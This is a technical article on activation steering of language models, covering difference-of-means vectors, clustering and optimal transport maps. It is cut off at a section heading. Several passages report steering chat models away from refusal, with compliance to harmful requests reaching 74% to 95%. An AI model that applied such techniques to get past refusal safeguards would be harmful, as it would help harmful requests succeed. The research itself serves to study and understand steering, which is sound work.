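# Steering language models with clustered activations and optimal transport

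## What is activation steering, and what does one global direction do?

Activation steering is a family of techniques that change what a language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its weights. A developer who wants a model to produce fewer insults could retrain it on cleaner text or ask for politeness in the prompt. With steering, the developer instead adds a vector to the model's internal state at every step of generation. The most common version computes a single vector in advance and uses it for every input. Newer methods compute a different vector for each input, and the single vector is the baseline they are measured against.

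### Hidden states

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds a correction to every token's vector, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

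*One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) compares single-vector steering with a newer method that uses many vectors. It tests both on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers and hidden states of 2,304 numbers, and on IBM's Granite-3.1-2B, which has 40 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers.

Layers also let tokens exchange information through a mechanism called attention, so a token's hidden state can carry information about all the text before it. After an edit at layer 13 of Gemma, the 13 layers above all compute on the altered vector. The effect of a fixed vector therefore depends on both the hidden state it is added to and the computation that follows (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026), so the same edit can have different effects in different places.

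### Source set and target set

Researchers build a steering vector from two sets of hidden states. The source set comes from texts with the trait to be changed, and the target set comes from texts with the trait wanted instead. For toxicity, Makarov took 2,000 comments from the public Jigsaw dataset that human raters had labelled toxic, and 2,000 that had no toxicity label of any kind. The non-toxic set therefore excludes comments flagged only as obscene. Makarov then ran up to 128 tokens of each comment through the model and recorded the hidden states at a layer halfway through the model.

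The same approach works for refusal. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) introduced the many-vector method CHaRS in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*. They used 416 harmful requests as the source and 512 ordinary instructions as the target. A chat model normally refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary instructions, so the step from source to target leads away from refusal.

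A comment yields one hidden state per token, and the researcher has to choose how to represent the comment with them, a choice called pooling. The researcher can average all the hidden states into one point, keep only the last token's because attention has given it access to the whole text, or keep the tokens as separate points. For the third option, Makarov kept up to 16 tokens per comment, which gave about 30,000 points on each side. Some positions must be excluded under any pooling. On Granite, the first token's hidden state has a median length of 4,146, against 14.4 for the other tokens, and would dominate the token-level vector if included.

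Pooling can matter a good deal. In Makarov's runs on Gemma at the same steering strength, mean toxicity was 0.008 with a vector from last tokens, 0.022 with one from text averages and 0.025 with one from separate tokens. The last-token vector lowered toxicity most because it pushes harder per unit of strength. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that, across three models and four families of tasks, changing only the source of the activations substantially changed how often steering succeeded. The strongest vectors came from states in which the model was about to produce the behaviour.

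### One vector for every token

Write $X_S$ for the source set and $X_T$ for the target set. The mean of a set is the average of its points, coordinate by coordinate:

$$m_S = \frac{1}{|X_S|}\sum_{x \in X_S} x, \qquad m_T = \frac{1}{|X_T|}\sum_{x \in X_T} x.$$

The difference of means, or DiM, is the vector from the first mean to the second:

$$\Delta = m_T - m_S.$$

During generation, the steering code replaces each hidden state $x$ at the chosen layer by

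$$x + \alpha\, d(x), \qquad \text{with } d(x) = \Delta \text{ for every } x.$$

Here $d(x)$ is the push, the vector that a method adds to a hidden state, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. DiM uses the same push for every token, so the hidden states for a slur, a comma and the word "the" all move by $\alpha\Delta$. At $\alpha = 1$, the mean of the source set moves exactly to the mean of the target set. At $\alpha = 0$, the states don't change, and a negative $\alpha$ moves them the other way, toward toxicity in this example.

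Steering strengths from different papers are hard to compare because the vectors are scaled differently. Some papers, such as *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), first rescale the vector to length one, so that $\alpha$ alone sets the size of the shift. Others, including Makarov's, leave $\Delta$ at its original length.

Researchers added such vectors to activations before they systematically used means to compute them. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, subtracted the activations of the prompt "Hate" from those of "Love" and added the result while the model continued other text. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a small model, raised the share of continuations containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%. However, a vector from a single pair of prompts is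 noisy. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the differences over many pairs. The two prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, so the subtraction cancelled most of what was unrelated to the behaviour. Toxic and non-toxic comments do not come in such pairs, so any other average difference between the two groups, such as topic, also enters $\Delta$.

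Panickssery and colleagues also tried every layer and found the largest effect at layer 13 of the smaller Llama 2 model, with nearly as large an effect at neighbouring layers. The results varied by behaviour. On the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, while adding the sycophancy vector lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

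*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that researchers have not settled on the best way to build a steering vector, but it cites a comparison by Im and Li in which the difference of means outperformed the alternatives.

Directional ablation and sequential steering start from the same ingredients. Directional ablation rescales $\Delta$ to a unit vector $\hat r$ and replaces $x$ with $x - \hat r(\hat r^\top x)$, which removes the component of the hidden state along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. Sequential steering edits every layer in turn, fitting each layer's edit on hidden states that the edits to earlier layers have already shifted. Abdullaev and colleagues used it for toxicity, following the Activation Transport method of Rodriguez and colleagues.

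### What the means leave out

A set of hidden states is a cloud of points in a space with thousands of dimensions. The mean is the cloud's centre, and the covariance describes how far the points spread along each coordinate and which coordinates tend to rise and fall together. A round cloud and a long, tilted one can have the same mean but very different covariances. Adding $\alpha\Delta$ shifts the whole source cloud without rotating or stretching it, so if the target cloud has a different shape, the two won't match even when their means do.

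A full covariance for Gemma's 2,304 coordinates has about 2.7 million separate entries, far more than a few thousand texts can determine well. Abdullaev and colleagues say they don't estimate full covariances because of noise and the computation required.

A cloud can also consist of several denser groups, or clusters. Researchers usually find them with k-means. They choose the number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm places $k$ initial centres among the points. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats both steps until the centres stop moving. The final centres are called centroids, written $\mu_i$ for the source set and $\nu_j$ for the target set. A cluster's occupancy is the share of its set's points that fall in it, written $p_i$ for the source set and $q_j$ for the target set. With $k = 1$, the only centroid is the mean of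 the set, so DiM is the one-cluster case.

K-means can produce different clusters from different starting centres, so careful studies repeat it with other random seeds. It also returns $k$ clusters from any cloud with enough distinct points, even a smooth one with no gaps, so its output is not evidence that the data had groups to begin with.

### Measuring the effect and its cost

To measure toxicity, researchers have the steered model continue a set of prompts, and a second model, called a classifier, estimates the probability that each continuation is toxic. Makarov used 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection, all already fairly toxic, and generated up to 50 tokens after each. The main classifier, toxic-bert, was trained on Jigsaw comments, the same kind of data used to compute the steering vector, so the vector might remove only what this classifier detects and miss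 other forms of abuse. Makarov rescored the main results with classifiers trained on different data, which reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it.

The measure for refusal, often called the attack success rate, is the rate at which the model complies with requests it normally refuses. Abdullaev and colleagues steered chat models on 104 harmful requests that they had not used to build the vectors, and used a classifier to identify harmful answers.

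Fluency needs its own measure, and the usual one is perplexity. A language model goes through the finished text and assigns a probability to each token given what came before. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier text})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 6 means that the scoring model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens. Lower is usually better, but a model stuck repeating a phrase also gets low perplexity because its text is very predictable. Makarov therefore also measured distinct-4, the share of four-word sequences in a continuation that are distinct, which drops when text loops.

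General-ability benchmarks measure whether a steered model can still do other things. MMLU, for example, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The CHaRS paper used shortened versions of five such tests. On Gemma2-9B-Instruct, its baseline of adding the difference of means brought compliance with harmful requests to 91% but lowered the average benchmark score from 71 to 51. Another baseline, removing the direction, brought compliance to 80% and lowered the score by about one point. On the six other models, adding the vector lowered the score by five to ten points.

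The same trade-off appears in toxicity as the steering strength rises. The table gives the mean toxicity that Makarov measured with DiM fitted on separate tokens.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Gemma-2-2B | Granite-3.1-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 0.167 | 0.213 |
| 1 | 0.092 | 0.124 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.077 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.050 |

At strength 3, the single vector removes 85% of the toxicity on Gemma and 76% on Granite, but the median perplexity of the continuations is 33% and 36% higher than without steering. Perplexity also rises by 23% and 28% for continuations of prompts that were harmless from the start. Panickssery and colleagues ran into the same limit on Llama 2 and kept to small multipliers, because larger ones degraded the text according to both human readers and an automatic judge.

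The reasons a stronger push should reduce fluency are partly conjecture. The layers after the edit learned to work on hidden states the model itself produces, and a large push can move a state well outside that range. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found steering vectors of length 211 and 20 in two models, where the typical natural change in the activations had length 2.7 and 0.8, respectively. Those vectors represented tasks rather than toxicity, so the ratios may not carry over, but they show how far outside the normal range steering can go. DiM also moves the activations of every token, including the many unrelated to toxicity.

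Because of this trade-off, comparing methods at equal strength can be misleading. Suppose another method adds $1.5\Delta$ to each hidden state at strength 1. At strength 2 on Gemma, it would leave a toxicity of 0.025 against DiM's 0.046, and would seem almost twice as good. But it would be adding $3\Delta$, as DiM does at strength 3, so it would produce the same text with the same loss of fluency.

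Comparing methods at equal effect as well solves this problem. Makarov ran DiM at strengths up to 6, plotted its perplexity against its toxicity, and read off the perplexity DiM would have at the toxicity the other method reached. In this comparison, the imaginary rival shows no advantage, as it should, and a method improves on DiM if it has lower perplexity at the same toxicity. However, the toxicity score also falls when text collapses into fragments, so a low score is weak evidence of successful steering unless the repetition measure shows that the model is still writing sentences.

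## When does a single global direction fail?

DiM shifts every hidden state by the same vector, which suits all of them only if they all need the same shift. A small example, worked out by hand, shows what happens when they need different shifts.

### Two clusters that need opposite pushes

Suppose a model's hidden states have two coordinates instead of thousands. Its source set has a large cluster with centroid $\mu_1=(0,0)$ and occupancy $p_1=0.75$, and a small cluster with $\mu_2=(10,0)$ and $p_2=0.25$. The target set also has two clusters, one with centroid $\nu_1=(0,4)$ and occupancy $q_1=0.75$, and the other with $\nu_2=(10,-4)$ and $q_2=0.25$. Each source cluster is 4 units from one target cluster and about 10.8 units from the other. If each source cluster moves to the nearer target cluster, the large one moves up by 4 and the small one moves down by 4.

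The two means and their difference are

$$m_S=(2.5,\,0),\qquad m_T=(2.5,\,2),\qquad \Delta=(0,\,2).$$

Three quarters of the points need to go up, so the average points up, and DiM pushes the small cluster the wrong way.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Large cluster lands at | Distance to its target | Small cluster lands at | Distance to its target | Average distance | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
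| 0 | (0, 0) | 4 | (10, 0) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | (0, 2) | 2 | (10, 2) | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | (0, 4) | 0 | (10, 4) | 8 | 2 | 16 |

No single strength moves both clusters closer to their targets. At strength 1, the source mean lands on the target mean, but the large cluster has covered only half the distance to its target, and the small one is now 6 units from its target, up from 4. Strength 2 brings the large cluster all the way but leaves the small one 8 units away, and strength −2 does the reverse.

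The average distance does not show this. It falls from 4 to 3 to 2 as steering gets stronger, so a researcher who looked only at that column would conclude that stronger steering works better, even though a quarter of the points move further from where they should be. The average squared distance, which gives large misses more weight, is lowest at strength 1.

By that squared measure, no other single vector beats DiM. Let $D_1=(0,4)$ and $D_2=(0,-4)$ be the displacements that the clusters need. For any fixed vector $v$,

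$$\sum_i p_i\,\|D_i-v\|^2=\sum_i p_i\,\|D_i-\Delta\|^2+\|v-\Delta\|^2 .$$

Choosing $v=\Delta$ removes the last term. The other term, which is 12 in this example, measures how much the needed displacements differ, and no single vector can reduce it. It would be zero if the small target cluster lay at $(10,4)$, because $\Delta$ would then be $(0,4)$ and would move both clusters to their targets at strength 1. Multiple clusters are therefore a problem for a single vector only when they need different displacements.

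Distances between hidden states also don't directly measure behaviour. If the layers after the edit computed a single linear score for toxicity, adding $\alpha\Delta$ would change that score by the same amount for every input. One vector can help some inputs and harm others only if the later layers respond to it differently in different regions of activation space. Experiments are needed to show whether they do.

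### How much the effect varies

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on each input, whereas earlier work had mostly reported averages. They tested two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 datasets. Most of the datasets were collections of multiple-choice questions that a language model had written to test for one trait. For each dataset, they computed a difference-of-means vector from the hidden states at the answer letter in 40% of the questions, and kept half the questions for testing.

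Tan and colleagues then steered the model on each test question at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they recorded the score (logit) of the answer that shows the trait minus the score of the answer that doesn't. A question's steerability is the slope of a line fitted to these seven values. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the trait it should strengthen, and they call such inputs anti-steerable.

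Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable. The values usually formed one peak in datasets with a high median, such as the one for corrigibility, but more often formed two in datasets with a low median, sometimes with one peak below zero. This is the pattern we would expect from the two-cluster example.

The answer letters could produce the same pattern, though. A vector that only makes the model favour the letter B would raise the score wherever B is the answer that shows the trait and lower it wherever A is. Half the inputs would then respond correctly and half in reverse, even if the trait had no clusters. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters in their data to prevent this, but many datasets were still easier to steer toward one letter, or toward "Yes" rather than "No". The favoured letter was B for corrigibility and A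 for a dataset on self-awareness. These preferences explained a large part of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. Two peaks in the effect are therefore weak evidence that the trait has two clusters.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried to fix the problem with better prompts. They used 36 datasets from the same collection and the same Llama model. For each dataset, they built seven vectors, one per prompt type, each from 250 questions. The prompt types were different combinations of an instruction to show or avoid the trait, five worked examples, and an answer already filled in. On 500 test questions per dataset, every prompt type worked on average, and none was clearly best. But 29% to 43% of answers moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type, and the share in individual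 datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

Steering worked better on datasets whose questions gave similar directions. Each question's difference is the hidden state with the trait's answer minus the hidden state with the other answer, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Braun and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Datasets with higher average similarity had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. In the two-cluster example, the similarity is 1 for the large cluster and −1 for the small one, so the average weighted by cluster size is 0.5.

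However, the average similarity can also be 0.5 without clusters. This happens if every difference is 60 degrees from $\Delta$ but leans away in its own random direction. DiM then moves every input partly the right way, and clustering the inputs doesn't help, because the direction of an input's lean can't be predicted from its location. Low agreement therefore means that one vector summarizes the differences poorly, but it doesn't guarantee that a few vectors would summarize them well.

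In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends this work, Braun (2026) plotted the lengths of the differences for all 36 datasets and found roughly one symmetric peak in each. Braun concludes that some traits are unreliable because the differences disagree in direction, not because their distributions have several peaks.

The evidence about length is good, but it doesn't rule out clusters. Both displacements in the two-cluster example have length 4, so a plot of their lengths has a single peak even though they point in opposite directions. A more informative measure in the thesis is the average length of the differences divided by the length of their mean. This ratio is 1 if all the differences point the same way, and rises as they cancel out. It was around 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. In the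 two-cluster example it is 4/2 = 2, so the differences in the least steerable datasets cancel much more than two opposing clusters of these sizes would.

It is also unclear whether disagreement causes the unreliability. Adding an instruction or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more. With an instruction and no filled-in answer, ten questions gave nearly the same vector as the full data in most datasets. Yet the vectors from these prompts steered no better than the others. The extra agreement may come from text that all the prompts share, in which case it is weak evidence about the trait. Braun acknowledges that the results are correlations and that both agreement and reliability could depend on whether the model represents the trait along one consistent direction.

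### Causes other than clusters

A poor choice of layer can make a steering vector fail, but it is unlikely to explain the large differences Tan and colleagues found between datasets. They tried every layer on separate validation questions and found that the best one was nearly the same across datasets, so they used layer 13 of Llama and layer 21 of Qwen throughout. When someone steers a new model at an untested layer, though, the layer is a likely cause of failure.

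Too little data would make the vector noisy. Braun compared vectors from small samples with a reference vector built from 500 pairs, and for most datasets 150 pairs were enough to reach a cosine similarity above 0.95. Beyond that point, more data of the same kind would barely change the vector. The less steerable datasets needed more pairs to produce a stable vector, as one would expect if their differences cancel more.

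The thesis gives little reason to suspect that a badly chosen strength is being mistaken for a bad direction here. The lengths of the differences varied little within a dataset, so one strength should suit most inputs about equally well.

A trait may also be weakly separated, meaning that the two sets overlap. Braun and colleagues projected both sets onto the line through their means and divided the distance between the projected means by the typical spread. The sets lay far apart for easily steered traits and overlapped for others. Clusters can cause a low ratio, so weak separation is not a competing explanation. In the two-cluster example, both source clusters project to 0 on the vertical axis and the target clusters to 4 and −4. The means are 2 apart and the typical spread is $\sqrt{6}\approx 2.4$, so the ratio is only about 0.8.

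Another direction might separate the sets better than DiM. Braun fitted two linear classifiers and found directions along which the sets overlapped little or not at all, even for the traits that were hard to steer. But Braun fitted and plotted the same 1,000 activations, and hidden states in this Llama model have 4,096 coordinates. With more coordinates than points, a linear classifier can separate almost any division of the points into two groups, including a random one. Only activations left out of the fitting could show whether the separation is real and DiM misses it. In the two-cluster example, no straight line separates the sets, because the segment joining the source centroids crosses the segment joining the target centroids at $(5,0)$.

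Vectors can also fail when the prompt changes. Tan and colleagues extracted vectors from plain questions and applied them after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Traits that were easy to steer before mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen, but the average effect was smaller. Vectors transferred somewhat less well when the unsteered model already behaved differently under the two prompts. This is a practical problem because people usually steer a model toward something it wouldn't do by itself.

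Much of the variation in steerability comes from the datasets rather than the models. The same datasets tended to be steerable in both Llama and Qwen (rank correlation 0.77), even though the models differ in size and architecture. Tan and colleagues suggest that the hard datasets may be too small or of poor quality, that the models may not represent those traits linearly, or that the models may represent what people call one trait as several separate behaviours. They left this last possibility, the cluster hypothesis, for future work.

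### Do hidden states form clusters?

Abdullaev and colleagues support the hypothesis with plots and examples. The plots show last-token hidden states from Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, reduced to two dimensions and coloured by k-means cluster. Half use principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the two directions along which the points vary most. The others use t-SNE, which arranges the points so that close neighbours stay close. The colours form recognisable regions, but k-means would also divide a smooth cloud into regions. Gaps in the t-SNE plots are unreliable because the method can exaggerate or create them.

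Abdullaev and colleagues used k-means to cluster the last-token hidden states of harmful instructions in Gemma2-9B-Instruct into ten groups, then labeled each group by hand. One group contains requests for bombs and chemical weapons, another contains requests for malware, and another contains plans for theft and fraud. K-means doesn't use labels, so the hidden states must carry some information about the type of harm.

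But some of the groups seem to follow wording as much as subject. All four examples in the group on theft and fraud begin with "Outline", and those in a group on harmful apps begin with "Develop" or "Design". Requests for harmful software appear in both the apps group and the malware group. People can also find a theme in most collections of similar sentences. A stricter test would have people label the groups without knowing whether each came from k-means or from a random division of the same instructions.

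The two-cluster example assumes that the source activations form distinct groups and that each group needs a different push. The ten groups all come from the source set, so even if they were convincing, they would support only the first assumption. Requests for bombs and requests for fake reviews may well occupy different regions and still need the same push to get past a refusal. Abdullaev and colleagues also varied the number of clusters from 1 to 15 and found no clear relation between that number and the rate of compliance. The best number depended on the model and the kind of edit, which gives no sign of a natural number of groups.

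The evidence is weaker for toxicity. Insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity groups plausibly occupy different regions, but Makarov did not check this and tested only how well maps built on that assumption steer.

A better test is to compare the real cloud with an artificial one that has the same mean and covariance but no clusters, after reducing both to a manageable number of dimensions. If k-means fits the real points much more tightly, the real cloud has structure that its covariance doesn't explain. If the clusters are real, they should also reappear in a different half of the texts, and few new points should fall between the centroids.

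For steering, the needed displacements matter more than the gaps. Multiple-choice datasets allow a direct test because each question comes with its own difference. A researcher could cluster the source states on some of the questions and check on the rest whether knowing a question's cluster helps to predict its difference. The cluster predicts the difference perfectly in the two-cluster example, but it adds nothing to the average if the differences lean in random directions. When the texts don't come in pairs, as with toxic comments, the researcher could build a vector for each cluster and try it on new prompts from that cluster and from the others. If a cluster's own vector works no better on its prompts than the other clusters' vectors do, the clusters may be real but don't matter for steering.

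### How good is one vector?

A single direction can fail on particular inputs or traits, as in the cases above, and still work well on average. Makarov cites Im and Li's comparison and AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, as evidence that DiM remains a strong baseline on broad tests. DiM also removed most of the toxicity on both models in Makarov's own experiments.

Refusal is an even better case for a single direction. Adding the difference of means brought compliance with harmful requests to between 74% and 95% on the seven chat models that Abdullaev and colleagues tested. They divided the same kind of requests into ten groups, but one vector works on most of the requests despite the differences between groups. A method that steers each group separately therefore has limited room to improve on a single vector.

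A weak result with DiM also doesn't prove that the task needs several vectors, because a different single vector may do better. Makarov found one such case, a nearly constant push that left less toxicity than DiM at the same strength. Venkatesh and Kurapath reported in a 2026 study, which Makarov cites, that vectors pointing in quite different directions can have much the same effect. Braun and colleagues found that vectors for the same trait from different prompt types had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 but similar average effects. The direction of $\Delta$ is therefore not the only one that works, and finding another doesn't by itself show that a method is better.

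The vectors had similar effects on average, but not on individual questions. Braun found that vectors from different prompt types tended to succeed on the same datasets, but their effects on individual questions within those datasets were much less similar. For the vector built from five worked examples, these effects correlated negatively with those of many other vectors. Choosing a vector for each input could therefore work better than using any single vector, provided that the hidden state can be used to identify the right one.

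## How does optimal transport turn two sets of activations into a steering map?

A steering map assigns every hidden state a new position. DiM adds the same vector to each one. Optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total transport cost, provides other maps and includes DiM as a special case.

*Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) introduces the subject with a problem that goes back to Gaspard Monge, in which a worker wants to shovel a pile of sand into a new pile of a given shape with as little work as possible. In steering, the source set of activations is the first pile and the target set is the second. Moving the activations as little as possible is a sensible aim because large pushes tend to damage fluency, though the shortest move in activation space isn't guaranteed to do the least damage to the text.

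### Moving mass at the lowest cost

Suppose each point in the source set has a mass, and the masses add up to 1. A transport map $T$ sends each source point $x$ to a new position $T(x)$ so that the moved mass forms the target distribution. The usual cost of moving a unit of mass from $x$ to $y$ is the squared distance $\|x-y\|^2$. The map with the lowest total cost is called the Monge map.

If both sets have the same number of equally heavy points, the task is to find the pairing with the lowest total transport cost. Trying every pairing is infeasible even for sets of 70 points, which allow more than $10^{100}$ pairings, but Peyré and Cuturi describe algorithms that find the best one efficiently.

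A map must send all of a point's mass to one place, so sometimes no map can turn the source distribution into the target. In the two-cluster example, if each cluster is treated as a single point at its centroid, the source and target occupancies are both 0.75 and 0.25, so a map can send the large cluster to the large one and the small cluster to the small one. If the target occupancies were 0.6 and 0.4, the large source cluster would have to be split, which a map can't do.

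In 1942, Leonid Kantorovich removed this obstacle by allowing the mass at one point to go to several places. His version looks for a transport plan $\pi$, also called a coupling. The plan is a table in which $\pi_{ij}$ is the mass that goes from source point $i$ to target point $j$. Its rows must add up to the source occupancies $p_i$ and its columns to the target occupancies $q_j$. In the original example, these totals leave only one free number, $t$:

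| | To $\nu_1=(0,4)$ | To $\nu_2=(10,-4)$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From $\mu_1=(0,0)$ | $0.75-t$ | $t$ | 0.75 |
| From $\mu_2=(10,0)$ | $t$ | $0.25-t$ | 0.25 |

The squared distance from each source centroid is 16 to the nearer target and 116 to the farther one, so the total cost is $16(1-2t)+116\cdot 2t = 16+200t$, which is lowest at $t=0$. If the target occupancies were 0.6 and 0.4, the best plan would send 0.6 of the large cluster's mass to $\nu_1$ and the remaining 0.15 to $\nu_2$, at a total cost of 31.

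The lowest possible cost is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions:

$$W_2^2=\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,\|x_i-y_j\|^2 .$$

It is 16 in the example. For continuous distributions, an integral replaces the sum. *Large-Scale Optimal Transport and Mapping Estimation* (2017) summarizes a theorem by Yann Brenier, which guarantees that a Monge map exists for squared distances if the source distribution has a density, meaning that its mass is spread out smoothly. *Entropic Optimal Transport between Unbalanced Gaussian Measures has a Closed Form* (2020) explains that in this case, splitting mass doesn't lower the cost, and Monge's and Kantorovich's formulations give the same distance.

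Every plan moves the source mean to the target mean, so its average displacement is $\Delta$ and its cost is $\|\Delta\|^2$ plus the variance of the displacements around $\Delta$. In the example, $\|\Delta\|^2$ is 4 and the variance is 12, the same 12 that no single vector could remove. If the target distribution is a shifted copy of the source, moving every point by $\Delta$ makes the variance zero, so DiM is the optimal map whatever the distributions' shape.

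### The map between two Gaussians

Monge maps are hard to compute in spaces with thousands of dimensions. *Large-Scale Optimal Transport and Mapping Estimation* called this an open problem, with the case of two Gaussians as a notable exception. A Gaussian is a bell-shaped distribution that is fully determined by its mean and covariance. Let $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_T$ be the covariances of the source and the target, and assume that both can be inverted. The optimal map is

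$$T(x)=m_T+A(x-m_S),\qquad A=\Sigma_S^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_S^{1/2}\,\Sigma_T\,\Sigma_S^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_S^{-1/2}.$$

Here $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is the matrix square root, the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues that gives $\Sigma$ when multiplied by itself. The map subtracts the source mean, multiplies by $A$ to give the cloud the target's covariance, and adds the target mean. A map like this, a matrix multiplication plus a shift, is called affine. Other matrices also produce the right covariance, for example by rotating the cloud first, but they move the points further than necessary.

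The squared distance has one part for the means and one for the covariances:

$$W_2^2=\|m_T-m_S\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_S+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_T-2\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_S^{1/2}\,\Sigma_T\,\Sigma_S^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}.$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_S$ is the total variance of the source. The three trace terms together equal the squared Bures distance, the transport cost of reshaping one cloud into the other once their means match.

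Now suppose both covariances equal $\Sigma$. The product in the middle of $A$ becomes $\Sigma^{1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{1/2}=\Sigma^2$, and its square root is $\Sigma$. This leaves

$$A=\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}=I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The map is therefore

$$T(x)=m_T+(x-m_S)=x+\Delta,$$

which is DiM at strength 1. The Bures term is $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma-2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma=0$, so the whole cost is $\|\Delta\|^2$.

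In one dimension, $A$ is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. If the source has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the optimal map is $T(x)=3+2x$. It sends $x=2$, which is two standard deviations above the source mean, to 7, which is two standard deviations above the target mean. DiM sends $x=2$ to 5. Both maps bring the mean to 3, but DiM leaves the standard deviation at 1.

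The push here is $d(x)=T(x)-x=3+x$. It is 5 at $x=2$, 1 at $x=-2$ and 0 at $x=-3$, and points below −3 move down. The squared distance is $3^2+(1+4-2\cdot 2)=10$, of which 9 comes from the shift and 1 from the stretching.

### Why the affine map still treats each set as one cloud

The push now depends on the input, but the map is computed only from the two sets' means and covariances, so smooth clouds and separate clusters with the same means and covariances get the same map. For sets that aren't Gaussian, the distance formula gives only a lower bound on $W_2^2$, according to *Leveraging Optimal Transport via Projections on Subspaces for Machine Learning Applications* (2023). The map still matches the target's mean and covariance, but it can miss everything else about the target's shape.

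An affine map can nevertheless do well on two clusters. Suppose the points in each cluster of the running example scatter around their centroid with variance 1 in both coordinates. The formula then gives approximately

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.99&-0.70\\-0.70&1.79\end{pmatrix}.$$

This map sends the large cluster's centroid to $(0.0,\,3.8)$ and the small one's to $(9.9,\,-3.3)$. Both are within 1 unit of their targets, while DiM leaves them 2 and 6 units away. The off-diagonal entries make the vertical shift depend on the horizontal position, which distinguishes the clusters. However, the map also stretches the clusters. The source and target clusters are round, but the mapped clusters are tilted, with a vertical variance of about 3.7 instead of 1.

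With a third cluster, the affine map can fail altogether. Any affine map moves a point halfway between two others by the average of their shifts. Suppose another source cluster at $(20,0)$ needs to move up by 4, like the one at $(0,0)$. An affine map that moves both outer clusters correctly must also move the middle cluster up by 4, although it needs to move down by 4. To handle such cases, Abdullaev and colleagues model each set as a mixture of several Gaussians instead of one cloud.

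### Matching covariances in practice

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, derived both maps without assuming that the activations are Gaussian. Among affine maps that give the source set the same mean as the target set, adding $\Delta$ changes the source activations least, measured by average squared distance. If the covariances must match too, the Gaussian map above changes them least. The first result justifies DiM as the smallest affine edit that aligns the means, but it doesn't show that aligning the means is enough to change behaviour.

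They tested both maps on toxicity with GPT-2 Large, fitting them on the last-token states of labelled comments. During generation, they edited a hidden state only if it was closer to the source mean than to the target mean, so even the fixed vector $\Delta$ was applied somewhat selectively. The share of continuations that a classifier rated toxic fell from 25% to 16% with the shift alone and to 9% with the full affine map. Perplexity rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the shift and to 30.7 with the affine map. These results don't show whether a larger shift would have reached 9% at a lower perplexity than the affine map.

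Covariance matching had a clearer benefit in a test of gender bias. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from a model's activations on short biographies. They measured how much the rate of correct predictions differed between men and women in the same profession. With Llama-2-7B, this gap was 0.143 without an edit, 0.139 after the shift and 0.085 after the affine map, while overall accuracy stayed between 78% and 80%. But they had first used PCA to reduce the activations to 768 dimensions, which makes the covariance much easier to estimate. In a similar test on dialect and sentiment, the shift and the affine map reduced bias about equally.

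Neither map reduced toxicity as much as the best specialized methods, most of which need extra training or gradient computations during generation. Singh and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the maps are fitted on last tokens but edit activations at every step. They also list the maps' linear form as a limitation.

### Activation Transport: one map per coordinate

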